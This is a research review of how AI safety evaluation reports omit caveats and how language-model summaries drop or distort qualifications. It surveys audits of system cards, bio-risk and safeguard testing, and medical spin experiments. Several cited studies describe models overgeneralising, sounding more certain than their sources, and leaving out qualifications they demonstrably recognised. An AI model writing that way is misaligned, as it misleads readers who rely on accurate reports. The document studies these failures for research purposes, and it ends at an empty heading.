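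A disclosed test condition can still mislead readers if nobody explains its effect, as one of the o3 results shows. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, and disclosed that each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. A journalist who wrote that o3 was no better at virology than o1 would have summarised OpenAI's report faithfully but would probably have been wrong. OpenAI could not have cited SecureBio's recommended method, which was published later, but it could have warned that the single-answer format might hide an improvement.

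Three reports are a very small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other developers had published far less or nothing. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison measures what companies reported without it as a guide. The scorers had helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people might score some items differently.

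### Who tested the model, and on what terms

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the testers than STREAM, which is mostly about the test. It calls for every report to justify its methods, state its assumptions and limitations, and cover six kinds of context: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The checklist has questions about non-disclosure agreements and about changes that would make the findings obsolete. Unlike STREAM's criteria, it also covers summaries, with questions about whether the executive summary explicitly states the evaluation's limitations and whether a non-technical reader could follow it.

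The team scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 by hand, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Information | Reports that gave at least some of it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Auditors' access, computing resources or time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| Auditors' background | 3 |
| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
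| What would make the findings obsolete | 0 |

Of the 18 reports that discussed their limitations, only eight did so comprehensively. The three reports counted as covering conflicts of interest and contracts tended to describe the contracts of people who had supplied human comparison scores rather than those of the auditors.

The sample includes general technical papers from developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek, which aren't expected to read like independent audits and which pull the averages down. But the outside evaluators did no better on independence. Seven of the 20 reports came from Apollo Research, METR or the British and American government institutes. All seven scored zero for information about selection, payment and conflicts of interest, and only three gave any information about access or resources. Readers who trusted these results because an outsider produced them had almost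 no way to judge how independent that outsider was.

One evaluation developer at an AI company told Staufer and colleagues that such details are often missing because time is short, or because writers believe the technical details are enough to prove quality. Developers and evaluators were also under little pressure to include more. Of the 21 laws, norms and company policies the team examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two about auditors' access.

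Some of this has changed. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, opens by stating that METR was under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had the right to approve the text, but this is one report from one evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a study of third-party assessment, found that public reporting of outside audits remained inconsistent, even within a single company, and that system cards often gave little detail about the auditors' methods.

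### Scoring by language models

Reading reports by hand is slow, so these samples are small. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the work and covered 50 models for less than $3. For each item on their list, a program searches the web for the developer's documentation. Three language models independently label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. The items' weights add up to 100, with almost half on safety tests and critical risks.

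By this measure, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models together lost more points for tests of deceptive behaviour than for any other item, 148 of a possible 200.

These figures are good enough to suggest where documentation is thin, but not to rank companies. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the automated scores and those of human readers, so the error rate is unknown. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one language model makes, but not those that all three share. If the search misses a document, the models will mark its contents as absent. The sample also includes vision models, and for some of them the lack of a deception test may not be an omission. The method is described inconsistently, with 23 items in the text and 36 in the table. The weights are also debatable, since red-team results and the developer's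 name are each worth 1 point.

### Results without an argument

A developer could report every test condition and still not explain why the results mean its model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, made this complaint in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

Stein-Perlman's first example is o3. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its High threshold for biological risk, though it was "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known threats. OpenAI cited four tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman points out that such scores seem to suggest a dangerous ability, and certainly don't rule one out. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise or specify what score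 would have changed its conclusion, though it may have had good reasons, for instance that written tests are much easier than laboratory work.

He also found that Anthropic dropped a caveat between two of its reports. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described its version of a biology test called LAB-Bench as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Its Claude 4 report left that out and said only that its models were below the threshold. Restoring the caveat would remove most of the reassurance, because a low score on a test that cannot rule out danger is not evidence of safety. Comparing a summary of the Claude 4 report with the report itself would not have revealed the omission, because the caveat was missing from the report too.

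The strongest criticism of the companies is that they explain too little. Stein-Perlman also argues that they test their models half-heartedly and so underestimate them, but he admits that his examples are cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic study. In one example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

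### With and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the research group FAR.AI argue that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what a model could do for someone who stole it or broke its protections, while tests with safeguards show how well those protections work. The team found that most companies published only one set of results. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had used versions of Claude that rarely refuse, without defining what that meant, and Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

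To illustrate the argument, the team tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
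| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A summary with only the first column would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. One with only the second would group o1 with the two weaker models, although o1 would be more useful to anyone who got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues could not test the models without safeguards, so they instead used questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They present the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety evaluation. Their survey of company practice was partly out of date when the article appeared in July 2025. It describes OpenAI as still promising a system card for o3, which OpenAI had published in April.

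### Whether later reports have answered the critics

Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 addresses much of both complaints. It discloses that Anthropic no longer relies on its automated research tasks, the kind of caveat that was left out of the Claude 4 report, and it gives browser-attack results for the model both with and without safeguards. Gaps remain, because the conclusion about AI research rests largely on staff impressions and the cyber chapter has no capability scores for Fable 5. OpenAI's account of its effort settings partly supplies the missing description of elicitation.

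Evidence about the whole industry is mixed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier Lag* cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford's rating of what AI companies disclose. Both could be true, because the index covers much more than safety tests, and an average can fall while the best reports improve.

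Publishing results with and without safeguards would not settle how safe a model is, either. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Two companies could both report that their models rarely comply with harmful requests, even if one tested against much weaker attacks.

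### Why developers leave detail out

The most serious reason for omitting information is that some details could help an attacker. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts information from biological evaluations into three levels. Developers can publish the first, share the second within trusted networks and keep the third private. The third level includes specific weaknesses of a model. The second includes in-depth evaluation methods and the detailed interpretation of results, which is much of what STREAM and Stein-Perlman want made public. But the first includes a study's limitations, so under the developers' own scheme, security is seldom a good reason to omit a caveat. For example, disclosing that a test allowed one attempt per task would not help anyone build a weapon.

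A second reason is contamination, since later models may train on published test questions. Reed and colleagues reply that one sample question carries far less risk than a whole test, and that a developer can black out sensitive parts such as a pathogen's name.

Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation methods may be valuable to competitors, and Mamirov and colleagues add that documentation takes staff time and can reveal how a company trains its models. These are plausible guesses about motives, and Anthropic does cite competition as a reason for withholding its measurements of research speed. Reed and colleagues recommend that an independent body see commercially sensitive details and make a public statement about them, as STREAM recommends for dangerous details.

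None of these reasons explains the most ordinary omissions, such as the number of questions in a public test or the score experts achieved on it, because this information is often already published. Haste or a failure to realise that readers would need the information seems a more likely cause.

### What these counts do not measure

All these audits check whether a fact is in the full report, not whether it is in the summary. A developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion in a 300-page card but leave all the caveats out of the first two pages. Another could publish a report with little detail and summarise it perfectly.

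Details left out of a summary add to those already missing from the report. If a report contains 55% of the details that a reader needs and a summary keeps half of those, the reader receives about 28%. The 55% is about the share of criteria that OpenAI at least partly met for its protocol test. The half is invented, because the audits measure only what reports contain and nobody has a good estimate of how much of that summaries keep.

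Checking a summary against its source can reveal only the caveats that the summary dropped. A caveat that the developer left out of the report may still exist elsewhere. Reed and colleagues took the missing expert scores for Gemini from three papers by other researchers, and Stein-Perlman found the warning about LAB-Bench in an older Anthropic report. Outside evaluators can make such searches easier. SecureBio publishes its own assessment beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers don't see its findings out of context. If no published document contains the caveat, even tools that gather results from many sources, such as the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues, can't recover it, because they cover only the published record.

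No 2026 audit appears to have counted the caveats missing from a representative set of summaries of AI safety evaluations. The closest is *Frontier Lag*, which examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts stated whether the mode was on, compared with 21.2% (111 of 524) of the full texts that the researchers could retrieve. If the two groups of papers are similar, about nine in ten papers that disclosed the setting left it out of the abstract. *Frontier Lag* also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general when the paper had tested particular models.

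A language model did the scoring here too, but with better checks than in the Atlas. Two people independently coded a sample, and the researchers used the result to correct the 52.5% estimate (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The nine-in-ten figure is much less certain. It compares overlapping but different sets of papers, so it does not count caveats that individual authors dropped. The researchers also did not rerun the experiments, so they can't tell how often the missing setting would have changed a conclusion. An academic abstract, written for specialists in a few hundred words, may omit more or fewer caveats than a developer's executive summary.

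## Experiments on summaries written by AI models

In experiments on AI-written summaries, researchers can give the same text to ten models, vary the request and compare every result with the source. This shows how a different writer or instruction changes what is left out, which an audit cannot show by counting the omissions in existing reports. Researchers have run such experiments with scientific, medical and financial texts. Nobody appears to have published one on AI safety reports, so the evidence in this section comes from those other fields.

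### Claims that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with their sources. The sources were abstracts from leading medical and general science journals for 4,300 of the summaries and full-length clinical articles for the other 600. Two coders looked for three kinds of overgeneralisation, which are shifts that make a result broader than it is in the source. The examples in the table are invented.

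| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified claim to a generic one | Three of the four models tested refused the request. | AI models refused the request. |
| From past to present tense | Heron refused the request. | Heron refuses the request. |
| From description to recommendation | Heron refused the request. | Schools should consider using Heron. |

A generic claim describes a whole category without a number or a word such as "some", so readers cannot tell whether it means most members or all of them. The present tense implies that a result holds beyond the particular test. A recommendation goes further still by adding advice that the researchers may have had good reasons not to give.

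One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the duration and the placebo, and added the word "safe", which is not in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote. A doctor who read only the summary could easily make a different decision from one who read the original.

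Other shifts count equally in the results but matter much less. DeepSeek changed a finding that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers to "is associated", but it kept the patients and the comparison group, so restoring the past tense would change few people's conclusions. The study therefore measures how often claims became broader, not how often summaries lost a material caveat. Recommendations were the rarest shift, though probably the most consequential. When the four older models summarised 200 abstracts on a plain request, they added a recommendation in 1.5% to 3% of cases and turned a quantified claim into a generic one in 6.5% to 26.5%.

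### How often it happened

The medical abstracts are the most informative part of the study because only 20 of the 100 already contained a generalised conclusion. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had one, which left little room for the models to increase the number. The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion when the models summarised the medical abstracts.

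| Writer | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the original abstracts | 20% | Not applicable |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not reported |
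| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, which is weaker than finding no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, and almost exactly as many as ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that did differ. The p-value was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. Peters and Chin-Yee had set a stricter cut-off of 0.025 for this analysis, which neither model meets. The evidence that Claude stayed close to its sources is much better for the two earlier versions.

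The study compared the models' summaries of the 100 full-length articles with summaries that medical experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for other experts. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

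An odds ratio is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalised, their odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 4.85 times as high correspond to about 55%, which is less than three times as many summaries. The abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely" and gives the odds ratio in brackets, so anyone who repeats the phrase without the ratio will probably exaggerate the difference. The comparison also makes human writers in general look more careful than they are, because the study did not include press officers, who have more reason than medical specialists to make a finding sound important.

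### Whether newer models still do it

All ten models are now old, so their rates are historical. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the latest of them in March 2025. Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that training on human ratings might reward confident, widely applicable answers. They did not test that explanation, and a trend among models from those years is weak evidence of what developers have done since.

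There seems to be no direct replication on current models. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how readers and models interpret generic claims, not how models write summaries. Laypeople judged such claims to be more generalisable and credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A model that treats "AI models refuse harmful requests" as nearly equivalent to a carefully limited finding might be more likely to omit the limits from a summary, but the study did not establish that link.

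*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly only 8% of the time and tended to overstate what related papers had established. All six frontier systems had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points between their judgements and their answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

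When Zyskind had the models check the full papers separately, they recognised most of their overstatements. Building the answer from the model's own judgement and those separate checks raised Astra's clear reporting from 8% to 95%. The information was available to the model, but it left it out when composing an ordinary answer. Although this experiment did not test summarisation, it casts doubt on the assumption that models lose qualifications because they fail to understand them and will stop doing so as they improve.

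Evidence from published writing is weaker. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, while assertive language stayed about the same. AI-assisted writing may have made the abstracts less cautious, but other things also changed in those years, including the research itself, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

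### Claims that sound more certain

A rewritten claim can keep its scope and still sound more certain than the original. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines certainty distortion as any change in expressed certainty, up or down. In one of its examples, a radiology report mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase attributed the enlargement to the disease.

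The study tested five models on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a wider audience. For the wider audience, they rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times report and the radiology sentences in plain language for a patient.

Belem and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score thousands of pairs. For each pair, they gave it the original and rewritten sentences, unlabeled, and had it rate on a five-point scale which one expressed more certainty. They then repeated the comparison with the sentences in reverse order and counted the pair as a tie if the two results favored different sentences.

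The team checked the judge against 129 people who rated 240 of the pairs. The judge's ratings correlated better with the average human view (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34), so it could reasonably stand in for one more human rater. But the people agreed with one another only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so many of the changes must have been subtle. Random errors by the judge would also make some unchanged pairs look distorted, in both directions, which makes the total rates less reliable than any consistent tilt towards certainty.

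| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

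News-style rewriting caused the most distortion for every model. Confident verbs such as "discovered" are normal in science journalism, but the style does not explain everything. By the same measure, only 23.9% of real news sentences about the same findings differed in certainty from the original. (Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, since journalists had other information and aims.)

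Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but in radiology it raised it three times as often as it lowered it. Llama 3.3 was also balanced on science, but it made radiology sentences less certain more often than it made them more certain.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In news rewriting, the rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.7 (55.7%) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (74.8%), but slightly higher for the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for its smallest version. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models were more likely to strengthen claims they already accepted, and found no meaningful correlation.

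When a model paraphrased its own output five times, most of the change in science texts came with the first paraphrase. In radiology texts the change accumulated, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain grew from 20% to 40%. Five independent 20% risks would have produced 67%. Even so, an AI summary of an AI-written article could express noticeably more certainty than either model would have introduced alone.

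### From sentences to whole documents

Belem and colleagues also had the models rewrite or summarise 500 whole academic abstracts and 800 whole radiology findings sections. Between 15% and 25% of the scientific claims changed in certainty, far fewer than in the single-sentence tests. But the changes were much more likely to be increases than in those tests, with increases 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, depending on the model. In the radiology sections, only 2% to 5% of claims changed in certainty. The team has not checked this version of its judge against human ratings, and treats the results as initial evidence.

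The method behind these lower rates can miss distortion caused by omissions, because it compares only claims that appear in both texts. If a summary keeps "Heron solved 4 of 50 tasks" word for word but drops the next sentence, which explains that the filters were on, the method would register no distortion because the remaining claim is as certain as before.

Another medical study, *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), found much higher rates. It tracked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty or absence, such as "possible pneumonia", in 1,200 clinical documents that three models summarised for other clinicians or rewrote for patients. Without special instructions, the models preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time, and turned roughly two in five of the expressions into definite statements. These figures are approximate because a simple program extracted the expressions,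 and two of the researchers found its output 82% accurate in a sample. The gap between these rates and the 2% to 5% above is too large for extraction errors to explain, and probably comes more from differences in how each team selected and matched its statements.

Summaries can mislead without sounding more certain than the original. For *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which were misleading. The summaries contained proportionally fewer tentative words than the transcripts, but also fewer words expressing certainty. A second model, which had to recognise misinformation, mistook one misleading video for a reliable one when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries.

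Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries made poor advice look authoritative by removing emotional and conversational cues and making technical and institutional terms more prominent. But the classifier also became more lenient in general. It wrongly rejected 6 of the 10 sound videos when given the full transcripts, and only 2 when given the summaries. The result shows that a summary can change a judgement without using overconfident words. It doesn't show how much of the change was a loss of accuracy, because there were only 10 sound videos and one person labelled them all.

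### What happens when the context returns

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of material omission. GPT-5.4-mini reduced 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models then read either the full text or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral.

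The summaries changed the judgement in 31.5% of cases. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since the judging models also gave a different judgement 7% of the time when they read the full text again. To find out what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues divided each filing into single facts and sorted them into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context, which included caveats, comparisons and offsetting information, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries.

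They then took the summaries that had changed a judgement, put the missing context back and had the models decide again. The models returned to their original judgement in 37% of these cases, compared with only 16% to 19% when the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts was added instead. The difference is good evidence that the models were responding to the missing context itself and not merely to a longer text. Most of the changed judgements still did not reverse, so they either had other causes or needed more than the restored facts to reverse them.

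Transcripts of investor calls, which are shorter, kept most of their context when compressed at a similar rate. Their summaries changed 24.9% of judgements, and restoring context had a smaller advantage over restoring other facts. This pattern is worrying for system cards, because a two-page summary of a 300-page document keeps less than 1% of it. But the judges in these experiments were language models, and people might notice different things.

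### Why two studies disagree about the remedy

Peters and Chin-Yee reached opposite results from Belem and colleagues on two practical questions. The first concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, a model always picks the word it rates most likely, which is called greedy decoding.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
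| Task | Summarise an abstract or article | Rewrite a single sentence, in the main tests |
| Measure | Whether a claim became broader | Whether a claim sounded more or less certain |
| Scorer | Trained people | A language model checked against people |
| Models | Ten, tested in 2024 and March 2025 | Five main models, most of them newer |
| Temperature 0 | 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion | 9% to 20% more distortion, mostly towards certainty |
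| Instructions | A request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds | Instructions lowered distortion but did not end it |

The two measures, certainty and breadth, can change independently. "The drug may help children" is hedged but still broad, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overgeneralised summaries contained hedges. Llama 3.3, which was tested in both studies, overgeneralised medical abstracts the most, yet it made radiology sentences less certain more often than more certain.

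Temperature may have had opposite effects in the two studies because the tasks differed. The most likely next words may often come from the abstract when a model summarises one, but from the stock phrases of confident journalism when it rewrites a sentence as news. If so, always choosing the most likely word would help preserve the abstract's past tense and numbers but make the news version more confident. Neither team tested this, and only 400 of the 4,900 summaries in the older study used temperature 0. Until someone varies both task and temperature in the same experiment, lowering the temperature is not a dependable way to protect caveats, and most chatbot users cannot change the setting.

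When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead improved. The instruction did not mention scope, tense or sample size, so a model could interpret it as allowing "is effective" in place of "was effective".

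Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the original request: to preserve the meaning, to add nothing unsupported and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together these lowered distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but one remained more common than the other. Only the instruction to preserve certainty made the two roughly equal in number, and about 40% of the sentences still changed.

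When Lee and colleagues asked models to include the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point, the share of judgements about the filings that changed fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with no increase in the permitted length. Du and colleagues found that telling a model to keep hedged statements hedged did not fully prevent distortion. Asking for the particular kind of qualification that matters is therefore worth doing, and probably works better than asking for accuracy, but it did not solve the problem in any of these studies.

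### How far the results apply to safety reports

Like these texts, safety reports are technical, attach conditions to numbers, and reach verdicts that are easier to repeat than the evidence for them. Models that drop a trial's dose and duration probably sometimes drop the number of attempts in a hacking test too. The direction of the error would be harder to predict. A medical summary that overgeneralises usually makes a treatment look better, whereas a safety summary that overgeneralises can be alarming ("Heron attacks networks") or reassuring ("Heron refuses harmful requests").

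The measured rates do not transfer to safety reports. Certainty distortion ranged from 12.5% to 75.3% across tasks in a single study, and nobody knows where system cards would fall in that range. More importantly, many caveats in safety reports contain no hedge. "The filters were off" and "The record already contained sabotage" are statements of fact, sometimes many pages away from the result they limit. Neither of the two main studies counted the loss of such caveats. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well compressed text preserves evidence, includes questions whose answer is correct only under a stated condition, but it was also not designed around safety evaluations.

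The closest work on AI documentation is *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), in which a language model wrote 48 model cards. The caveats section contained invented information in 7 of them. Inventing information is a different fault from omitting it, and these cards also cover matters other than risks, such as licences and intended users. Still, the result suggests that a summary can include a caveats section without giving the right caveats.

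An experiment to fill this gap would not be difficult. Researchers could take 20 recent system cards and evaluators' reports, preferably published after the tested models' training ended, so that the models could not draw on news coverage of them. For each report, two specialists would independently list ten caveats and mark the material ones before seeing any summary. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, usefully distinguishes whether a statement belongs in a summary from whether it appears there.

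Several current models would then write a one-page and a one-sentence summary of each report, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to keep the test conditions. Human writers would summarise the same reports at the same lengths for comparison, because a high rate of omission by the models might only reflect the lack of space. People should do at least part of the scoring, because automated judges can overlook omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an automated judge of clinical notes whose original instructions told it not to count omissions as errors.

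If about half of 200 caveats survived, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, or nearly 10 if caveats from the same report tended to be kept or omitted together. That is precise enough to reveal large differences between models, instructions and lengths. The researchers should also record whether each omission makes the tested system look safer or more dangerous, and whether a model summarizes its own developer's card more favorably than a competitor's. They could also restore the material caveats to some summaries and add equally long but immaterial details to others, as Lee and colleagues did, and have people instead of models make the decision.

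## Experiments on what readers conclude

Omitting a caveat from a summary matters only if including it would have changed what readers concluded. The best evidence on this comes from medicine and science news, where researchers have randomly assigned readers to different versions of the same text and compared their answers. Most of these experiments test spin, which is wording that makes a result look better than it is. Spin can include omission, such as leaving out a failed drug trial's main result, but it also includes stressing a minor result that came out well or calling a small improvement impressive.

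### Clinicians reading cancer abstracts

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 300 clinicians who publish, run or review research. The researchers chose abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from real cancer trials in which the new treatment had shown no significant advantage on the main outcome. Half of the clinicians read an original abstract, and the other half read a version from which the researchers had removed the spin. None of the clinicians knew what the study was testing.

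Everyone answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The group averages in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the trial? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
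| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

Spin raised the clinicians' opinion of the treatment, but their average rating stayed well below the middle of the scale, so it made them less sceptical rather than convinced. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35. (The abstract prints the interval for rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and so contradicts the p-value. A minus sign is probably missing before the 0.05.)

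The last two outcomes did not change significantly. Clinicians who read spin rated the study's importance slightly lower. But the difference in interest in another trial was 0.64, nearly as large as the 0.71 for benefit, so this result does not show that spin has no effect on interest.

The ASCO Post reports the figures correctly but says the researchers rewrote abstracts to add spin, when they actually rewrote them to remove it. The mistake makes the spin sound invented for the experiment, though it was already in the trials' published abstracts.

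### Patients, physiotherapists and family doctors

Later trials tested other readers. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) showed news stories about drugs to 900 members of an online community for patients and their carers. *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) tested 128 physiotherapists in India with a single abstract. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara and colleagues, 2017) tested 567 Japanese primary care doctors with five abstracts from psychiatry. All three papers asked readers to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to help patients or how much it would help.

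| Trial | Text | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues, patients | News of animal and laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Boutron and colleagues, patients | News of early human trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Boutron and colleagues, patients | News of late-stage randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
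| Khanpara and Prakash, physiotherapists | One abstract | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) |
| Shinohara and colleagues, doctors | Five abstracts, only the conclusions changed | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.07 (−0.42 to 0.28) |

The news trials come closest to testing a missing caveat, because the researchers added cautions to the versions without spin. In stories about animal studies, for example, they noted that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for use in patients. But the researchers also changed all 30 headlines, deleted exaggerated language from 29 of the stories and cut or altered interviews in 19, so the trials cannot show how much of the difference the cautions caused. The trials probably also overstate the effect of an ordinary news story, because when several stories covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin.

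The physiotherapists' other answers, including their ratings of the study's rigour and importance, did not change significantly. In a blog post, *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (2021), Khanpara and Prakash suggest that optimism about new treatments, difficulty with numbers and weak critical reading might explain why so many missed the spin. They did not test these explanations.

The Japanese doctors are the exception, because spin made no detectable difference to how beneficial they thought the treatment was. The interval makes even a small effect unlikely. They did, however, rate the overstated conclusions as less valid than the plain ones, at 3.9 against 4.8.

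This result contradicts the 2014 trial less than it appears to. That trial removed spin from every part of the abstract, whereas Shinohara and colleagues changed only the conclusion and reported the main outcome in full in both versions. More than 60% of the doctors said they had relied mostly on the results section, and only about one in six on the conclusion. Some of the spin was also very mild. Two of the five original conclusions acknowledged that the treatment had failed on its main measures, and one of them stated that exercise does not relieve hot flushes and similar menopausal symptoms.

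Shinohara and colleagues call the two studies complementary, which seems right. An overconfident conclusion may do little harm when the result it exaggerates is a few lines above it. Readers of a headline or a developer's executive summary often have no results section to check, so the Japanese trial is more reassuring about full reports than about summaries.

### When the plain version misleads too

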